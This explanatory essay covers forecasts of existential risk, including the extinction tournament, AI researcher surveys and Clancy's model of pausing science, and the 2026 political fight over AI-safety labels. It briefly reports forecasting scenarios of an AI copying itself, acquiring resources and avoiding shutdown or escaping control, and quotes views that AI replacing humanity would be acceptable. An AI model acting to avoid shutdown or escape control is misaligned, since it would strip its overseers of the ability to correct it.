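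The participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them within their own group, debated the other group in mixed teams, and finally read the other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts after each stage. Because a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about the more distant future.

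According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, the median specialist estimated a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9% and 1%. The table compares the extinction forecasts with Ord's estimates.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
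|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, found it awkward that both groups' estimates were so far below Ord's and his own. But Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, over a period about twenty years longer, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Although the specialists' overall estimate was lower than Ord's, they rated nuclear war as more than five times as dangerous as he did.

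Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of argument, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when nothing is likely to prove them wrong soon.

### Why the two sides disagreed about AI

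In April and May 2023 researchers tried again, this time on AI alone, with 11 people who were concerned about it and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group thought AI had about a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics about 0.1%. The researchers asked the two groups to work together to find out why they disagreed.

Despite these different estimates, both groups thought that AI able to outperform people at almost all economically important work would probably exist by 2100. Their longer-term forecasts were also similar. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance, and the concerned group about 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years.

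Most of the sceptics thought AI could cause harm, but they expected change to come slowly enough for people to adapt. The concerned group expected the danger much sooner. A finding by independent testers before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown would have mattered to both groups, but it would have narrowed their disagreement only slightly.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

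The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three others on AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

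By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

However, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the results, also reports that individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that always predicted no change. That rule can do well on ordinary questions but is useless for extinction, because it would be correct every year until extinction happened. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

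The institute had hoped that people's accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But it found almost no correlation between how accurately people forecast the near future and how likely they thought extinction was.

Whether the surprises about AI should raise the superforecasters' risk estimates depends on how the forecasters reached those estimates. Suppose Anna and Ben both estimate a 4% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Anna thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving by then and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Ben thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, Anna's estimate rises to 5% and Ben's to 40%.

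The sceptics in the 2023 study were more like Anna, since they already thought powerful AI was likely this century. Faster progress therefore shows that they were wrong about the timing, but not about the danger. It does make it less likely that people will have plenty of time to adapt, as the sceptics expected.

### When researchers expect advanced AI

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, used answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in 2023.

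When the survey asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the different definitions alone don't easily explain a 56-year gap. These dates are best treated as very rough.

### Whether they expect a catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked the researchers it surveyed how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He doubts that an outsider can learn much from a field that disagrees this much.

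The doubling of the median may reflect only a small change in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers and a few changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers said 10% or more. If only 49% had, the combined median would have been below 10%.

In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and experienced forecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, which relies mainly on the panel, concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds remain worryingly high.

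Other surveys use much lower thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But the survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded.

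Some surveys ask what people want instead of what they expect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Bostrom's calculations show that a person could favour this at a 2% risk of extinction or oppose it at 20%, so their answer does not tell us how likely they think extinction is.

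*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their typical answer was about 10%, the same as the latest human median. This is weak confirmation of the human estimate at best, because the models learned from text in which people discuss this question and often quote that figure.

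### Clancy: is faster science worth the risk?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy uses the tournament's forecasts to examine whether a philanthropist who speeds up science does good on balance, given that the same science may let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He leaves out AI because companies, rather than universities, now drive its progress.

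Clancy compares the normal course of events with a world in which science stops for one year. The pause costs people some future income and health, but it also delays the time of perils by a year. (He uses that term only for dangers from biology.) His simplest version imagines a parent who cares about one child, born as the danger begins, and one grandchild:

1. A year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. On Clancy's measure of wellbeing, this makes the grandchild's life 0.125% better.
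2. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of the rise, or 0.19 years, which makes a life about 0.26% longer.
3. The grandchild therefore gains about 0.386% of a life in total.
4. The child spends an extra year in the time of perils, with an added chance *d* of dying. The child's death would also mean that the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lives.
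5. Gain and loss are equal when 2*d* = 0.386%, or *d* = 0.19%.

In fuller models, which cover the whole population and the decades that discoveries take to spread, the break-even risk is between 0.13% and 0.15% a year. At 0.13%, engineered pandemics would kill about ten million people every year, roughly as many as died because of covid in 2021.

Clancy then works out what the tournament's forecasts imply. The last row of the table uses his preferred health model and measures the future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing.

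| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added yearly risk of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| A pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than | 19,000 years | 95 years |

Neither group forecasts a risk of death near the break-even level, so the benefits of faster science well exceed its harms if extinction is left out. Even under the specialists' forecasts, engineered pandemics would cancel only about 30% of those benefits.

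Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy the future. On the superforecasters' figures, Clancy's results imply that a year of science is worth about 0.03 years, or 11 days, of the world's present wellbeing. It also brings one more year with a 1 in 625,000 chance of losing everything that comes later. The expected loss equals the gain if the future is worth 0.03 × 625,000, or about 19,000 years of present wellbeing. On the specialists' figures, the gain is only 8 days and the chance of losing the future is far higher, so the expected loss outweighs the gain even if the future is worth just 95 years.

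Whether someone should favor pausing science can therefore depend on how much they discount the future. Clancy calculates that someone who accepts the specialists' forecasts should prefer a pause if they discount future wellbeing by less than about 1.4% a year. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold falls to about 0.05%. At the 2% rate used in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, science should continue under either set of forecasts. A longtermist who expects humanity to last for millions of years would want a pause under either set, unless faster science also ended the danger sooner.

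### Whose forecast to use

Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, for three main reasons. The first is that the people who best predicted others' answers, and so presumably understood their arguments, expected less danger. The 20% of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%.

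Clancy also suspects that specialists are pessimists by temperament. The third of participants most worried about AI saw a 0.14% chance that a natural event such as an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third saw a 0.01% chance. Since AI doesn't affect the likelihood of such events, he takes the gap as a sign of bias. He thinks pessimists are more likely to become specialists in catastrophe than optimists are to win forecasting contests.

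But the optimists may be the biased ones about volcanic eruptions. If very large eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, the chance of one by 2100 is about 0.45%. If one in three of those would kill a tenth of humanity, mostly through failed harvests, the chance of such a disaster is about 0.15%, which matches the worried group's estimate.

Clancy's third reason is past accuracy. In a project published in 2014, specialists forecast biological attacks by various groups for 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates implied 2.75 attacks and their lowest implied 1.23, but one happened. Clancy admits this is a small test. The tournament's results, which came after his study, showed no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups. The tournament also had only 14 biosecurity specialists, so inviting a few different people might have changed their median considerably.

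Clancy doesn't think the specialists' forecasts would settle the matter even if they were right. He sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, which would make it too late for a pause. If they haven't, he sees a 50% chance that faster science would get people out of danger sooner, as happened when researchers rushed to work on covid. That leaves 25% × 50% × 50%, or about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

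Even a small probability could decide the question for someone who values the future highly. By itself, a 6% chance of the specialists' risk works out to about 1 in 70,000, which outweighs 11 days of present wellbeing if the future is worth more than about 2,100 years of it. But Clancy gives the same 6% to the possibility that the specialists are right and faster science helps people escape the danger. The two effects might roughly cancel, and nobody knows which is larger. Clancy declines to multiply out the numbers, and recommends that funders support both faster science and separate work on its dangers.

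The forecasts somewhat support the idea that the danger will pass. The specialists' figures imply that, if no other great change comes first, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity is 0.18% before 2030, 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13% after that. The superforecasters' figures also rise and then fall, but only slightly. Clancy calls the evidence weak because the changes are mostly smaller than the differences between individual forecasters.

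### How much the numbers can tell us

Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written before the tournament, says that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, says that none of the combined forecasts looks reliable. It cites a review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones.

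Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and others about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the second describes only one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. Members of the public are even less consistent. College graduates gave a median of a few per cent when the tournament's organisers asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage, but below one in a million when the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events.

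Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the survey's questions were asked from the point of view of people who already believed in the danger. If others who thought as he did also refused, the published average would be too high. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations to the latest survey got a reply. If the people who didn't reply would have averaged 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6% instead of 18%. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were underrepresented, and some of them are very worried.

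Statements from those companies' employees have worse selection problems. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

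A low forecast is also a poor argument against safety measures. As one of Hanania's readers pointed out, some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If officials then cited the low forecast as a reason to do nothing, they would not impose the restrictions that had made it low. Ord's estimates raise the same problem because he also assumed that people would respond to the risks.

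It can be reasonable to give a number for the danger from AI without knowing how to estimate it well, because anyone deciding how fast to develop AI has to take some view of the danger. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and in the same interview called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate".

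In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped to run the tournament, says he doesn't think forecasts can solve hard problems on their own, but that decision-makers already rely on forecasts without stating them. For example, by Clancy's calculation, a government that funds faster biology because the benefits seem to outweigh the risks is acting as if engineered pandemics will add less than about 0.13% to the yearly risk of death, and as if the chance of extinction is too small to matter. If officials wrote those figures down, critics could dispute them.

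## How the positions are labelled and read

In 2026 American officials and journalists who disliked a forecast often attacked whoever produced it instead of disputing the number, using labels such as "doomer", "accelerationist" and "effective altruist". Some of these labels fit what the forecasters wrote, and others contradict it.

### "Effective altruists are against technology"

In mid-September 2026, a post on X read "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of President Trump saluting. The post was genuine, though Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine influenced effective altruism's founders, says in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took it for satire. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, traces it to @DoWCTO, a Defense Department account. According to Mother Jones' *The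 Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), the account belongs to the department's research and engineering office, run by Emil Michael, a former Uber executive.

The administration complained that effective altruists would slow American AI and let China win. An opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation claimed more broadly that America grew rich by managing risks instead of avoiding innovation out of anxiety, and would lose that prosperity if effective altruists set the pace of AI.

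What effective altruists have written and funded doesn't fit a general hostility to technology:

- **Growth.** Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, announced a $120 million fund in 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, to speed up economic growth and scientific progress.
- **Medicine.** Singer reports that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which expects the money to save over 340,000 lives. Much of it pays for malaria nets, drugs and vaccination.
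- **Energy.** In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, recommends more innovation in clean energy. He also treats technological stagnation as a danger in its own right.

They are much more cautious about engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Toby Ord wants companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and many effective altruists want to slow the most advanced AI. Their record on AI is mixed, however. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and some people with ties to the movement now build AI at Anthropic. The label is therefore wrong about their view of technology in general, but many of them do want to restrict advanced AI, the technology the administration most wants to speed up.

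Critics of effective altruism also disagree about what is wrong with it. According to Mother Jones, the *New York Post* described effective altruists as people who believe technology can solve all the world's problems. Mother Jones calls accelerationism an offshoot of effective altruism, although the founders of e/acc chose that name partly to mock effective altruism.

### "Accelerationists deny all risk"

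Marc Andreessen comes closest to this description, but he accepts some risks. In "Why AI Will Save the World", he considers five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, increase inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth, for which he proposes enforcing existing laws against crime and terrorism and using AI for defence. He also thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger.

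Other people who welcome fast AI development don't deny that it could end humanity, but don't think this would necessarily be bad. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, quotes the e/acc founder Guillaume Verdon as saying that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe shouldn't stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". He also quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who said, when asked, that human extinction would be OK if people really were holding the universe back. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called efforts to prevent such an outcome "speciesist".

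Hendrycks counts Sutton and Page as accelerationists, though neither founded the movement and Sutton's remark was conditional. Nobody knows how common these views are. The AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humanity should accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, but this is one person's impression.

Calling all three positions "accelerationist" hides what might persuade the people who hold them. Andreessen thinks the idea of AI escaping human control is a category error, so evidence that it happens could change his mind. Vitalik Buterin has "accelerationism" in the name of his programme but already thinks a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Those who hold the third position would be content for machines to replace people, so the same evidence might not trouble them.

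### One ideology or several?

In 2024 Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* that grouped seven movements as "TESCREAL". The letters stand for:

- **transhumanism**, whose supporters want to enhance people with technology, and **extropianism**, an early libertarian form of it
- **singularitarianism**, the expectation that superintelligence will transform the world
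- **cosmism**, which looks forward to minds spreading through space
- **rationalism**, here an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing
- **effective altruism** and **longtermism**

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of a "posthuman" future, and that their ideas go back to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that this vision drives the race to build AGI. On their reading, longtermists and accelerationists largely agree about what utopia would be and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to produce it.

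The texts offer some support. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" estimates how many lives, including simulated ones, space settlement could support. The e/acc "Notes" also express hope that intelligence will spread through space. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, cites a *New York Times* profile that describes Dario Amodei's enthusiasm, while at Princeton in 2007, for a book on the singularity by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Torres later worked as a research assistant on the book's sequel.

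In 2023, before the full paper appeared, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes compared the argument to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignored left-wing transhumanists. Another problem is that the bundle groups together people who publicly oppose each other. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, clearly belongs in it. Yet in September 2026, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accused effective altruists of orchestrating publicity for Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

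Torres can reply that people who share a goal often disagree about how to reach it. But the main practical question is whether to build superintelligence now, and knowing that someone belongs to the bundle doesn't reveal their answer. Many people also fear engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI without wanting to settle space.

The label can also be hard to apply to individuals. Torres counts Amodei among the first effective altruists, while Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified as one. The TESCREAL account seems most useful as a history of where some founders got their hopes. It can't show whether their arguments about risk are correct, since people can reach true conclusions from strange sources.

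### Would utilitarians give up humanity for happy machines?

Hendrycks aims the main charge in his essay at utilitarians, whom he considers more dangerous than accelerationists because they are more influential and sound kinder. His argument is roughly this:

1. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever experiences it.
2. AIs may become conscious. They might then get more happiness than people from the same resources, and exist in far greater numbers.
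3. The largest total would come from giving AIs almost everything.
4. Many influential people at AI companies lean towards utilitarianism.
5. If they had to choose between protecting humanity and allowing vast machine happiness, some might risk human extinction.

For the third step, Hendrycks cites "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, which considers a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and people 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium. Shulman and Bostrom argued that a tiny share of a settled universe could still make people far richer than they are today. If the resources were the 10^13 stars in Bostrom's earlier estimate, 0.01% would be a billion stars. Hendrycks has a good answer, which is that nobody could guarantee people would receive their share.

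The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. Hendrycks lists marriages, a shared house and past jobs that connect AI company staff to effective altruism, but these show only who knows whom. He also cites Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but this is another personal impression. In Mounk's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill complains that people confuse the movement with utilitarianism. Hendrycks also concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

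The fifth step also needs more support, because utilitarians have their own reasons to be careful. An AI that escaped control might not be conscious, or might fill the universe with suffering. Utilitarians also have little reason to hurry, since Bostrom's calculations in "Astronomical Waste" imply that safety matters far more than speed.

Hendrycks is right on the narrower point that total utilitarianism gives people no special protection against being replaced by a reliably happy AI. He reports that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the danger to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", the danger to humans. People who say they want to prevent existential risk may therefore disagree about whether human extinction would always count.

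He proposes that the American government eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. That would mean judging employees by what their philosophy might imply, even when they reject the implication. Still, the opening post of *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, written by an effective altruist, called the essay well informed and urged others in the movement to prepare an answer.

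### Bostrom, read as an accelerationist

Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" can be labelled in two ways. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström reads it as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent", and says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Bostrom says he was working out what follows if only people now alive matter, and that he doesn't hold that view all things considered.

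The passages that support Häggström are the most memorable. Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". His comparison with risky surgery and his reminder that 170,000 people die every day also support Häggström, and his advice to move quickly towards AGI sounds like a recommendation.

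The passages on the other side are drier. Bostrom says he takes the perspective of existing people, "leaving an analysis from the impersonal perspective for future work". He also sets aside digital minds that might have moral status. The second half of his advice is to pause once AGI exists, in many cases for months or years.

Häggström calls the statement about perspective a "deniability clause". He argues that Bostrom can publish alarming results and then say they merely follow from an assumption. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first, since people may act on it before the other calculation exists. Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper. He would want a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

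The objection about consent is strong, because a patient chooses surgery, while most of humanity would have no say in the launch. But "accelerationist" describes only part of the paper. Häggström mentions that it sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk of doom. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, that happens only if waiting would reduce the risk by less than about 0.06% of its current level per year, which would mean safety research was almost useless. If research made faster progress, waiting would be the better choice in the same model.

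Hendrycks and Häggström also criticise Bostrom for opposite reasons. Hendrycks objects that Bostrom gives great weight to future machines, and Häggström that he leaves out future people. Both can quote him accurately because they draw on papers of his that start from different moral assumptions.

### How the labels entered politics

American officials had been attacking AI safety advocates well before the September post. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires.

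In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, from a partisan newsletter, presented the refusal as effective altruists trying to set the rules for governments. The disagreement was about military contracts and civil liberties, so someone with no interest in existential risk could have taken either side.

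After Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, the attacks became a campaign. Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The *New York Post* ran a story about Soares's relationship with a sex writer that, according to *Mother Jones*, barely discussed his work. On the left, Futrelle (2026) in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* considered the movement's excesses far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complained about.

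Press guides classified the factions with mixed success. Texas Public Radio distinguishes "safetyists", who do research and campaign for regulation, from effective altruists, who mostly provide the money. But it lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, although he is a researcher and campaigner. The guide is more helpful on the right, showing that Trump's supporters are divided. His former strategist Steve Bannon joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference to demand restrictions on AI.

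Bannon was also among more than 60 Trump loyalists who signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First, asking Trump to approve powerful new models before their release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, and that some Trump allies suspected a fake grassroots campaign.

Both sides spent heavily on the November midterm elections. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

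| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Andreessen and other technology investors |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

Leading the Future won more often than Public First, partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost his primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that pro-AI groups changed tactics before the election in response to a backlash from both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz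 gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

Some of the spending may have been less visible. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* (Lorenz and Johnston) links a group tied to Leading the Future to several anonymous accounts that mocked its opponents, including one called "Doomers are dumb".

### Who profits from which argument

Every camp accuses another of acting out of financial interest. Critics of the AI companies say that warnings of extinction advertise the product, distract from present harms, or invite rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, citing the AI Impacts survey, in which 72% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also says that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.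 The profile of Amodei that Torres quotes supports the point about company leaders, because it describes a longstanding worry that the singularity could go wrong.

This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere person can still propose rules that happen to suit his company. Self-interest can also give a company reasons both to support regulation and to oppose it. Anthropic might profit from a law that burdens newcomers, but it would lose sales if a regulator blocked one of its models.

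Effective altruists have a financial interest of their own. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expected Anthropic's sale of shares to bring the movement billions of dollars. If so, people who fund AI safety will be richer when an AI company does well. On the other side, Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that regulation might slow down. Hendrycks, who singles out Anthropic, has advised its competitor xAI. TIME reports that he says he holds no xAI shares and takes a salary of $1 a year. Torres sells newsletter subscriptions and is raising money for an institute to oppose TESCREAL.

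These interests are a good reason to be cautious about claims that outsiders can't verify, such as a company's account of its own safety tests. They matter less for arguments that anyone can follow. Andreessen may profit from faster AI, but that doesn't change the fact that coal kills far more people than nuclear power. Similarly, Ord's point that progress can lead humanity to destroy itself sooner doesn't depend on who funds effective altruism.

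### What would change their minds

Few of these writers have said what evidence would change their minds. In "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen asks people who fear AI what would falsify their hypothesis, but he doesn't offer a test of his own. Tyler Cowen has asked the same people to publish a formal model of the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have been more specific. In a 2025 essay written with "AI 2027" authors, they agreed that very capable AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology.

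The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025 signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Bannon, among others, sets another condition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for it. Some officials have already wavered in response to evidence. Platformer reported in 2026 that a powerful new model had made the Trump administration reconsider its dismissal of AI safety, although the administration's September campaign suggests that the change didn't last.

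| Camp | Technology overall | AI | Who should decide | What would change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-optimists (Andreessen) | Solves any material problem | Build it fast; misuse is a real risk, takeover is not | Markets, under existing law | No test given in his AI essay |
| e/acc (Verdon) | Continues a tendency of nature | Build it as fast as possible; some accept AI successors | Competition | No test given in the "Notes" |
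| Tech right (Sacks) | Favours it, especially American technology | Stay ahead of China | Companies, with light federal rules | No stated test, though a new model made some officials reconsider |
| Progress studies (Crawford, Cowen) | Wants more, with safety as part of progress | Go ahead; Crawford wants thorough testing but no training licences | Mostly developers | Cowen asks for a formal model of the danger |
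| d/acc (Buterin) | Speed up defence first | Superintelligence could kill everyone | Many independent groups | Would support a hardware pause if liability proved too weak |
| Effective altruists and longtermists (Ord) | Good overall, with a few grave exceptions | Among the greatest dangers; many want it slower | Views differ; many want government oversight | For Ord, the value of faster progress depends on whether it brings humanity's end forward |
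| Safetyists (Hinton) | No shared view | Ban superintelligence for now | Scientists and the public | Scientific agreement on safety, and public support |
| AI as normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Spreads slowly enough for people to adapt | Strengthen the likely targets of misuse | Existing institutions, without tight control of models | Very capable AGI arriving soon |
| AI ethics (Gebru) | Judge each use by whom it harms | Deal with present harms; distrust the pursuit of AGI | The public, with companies held accountable | No general test stated |
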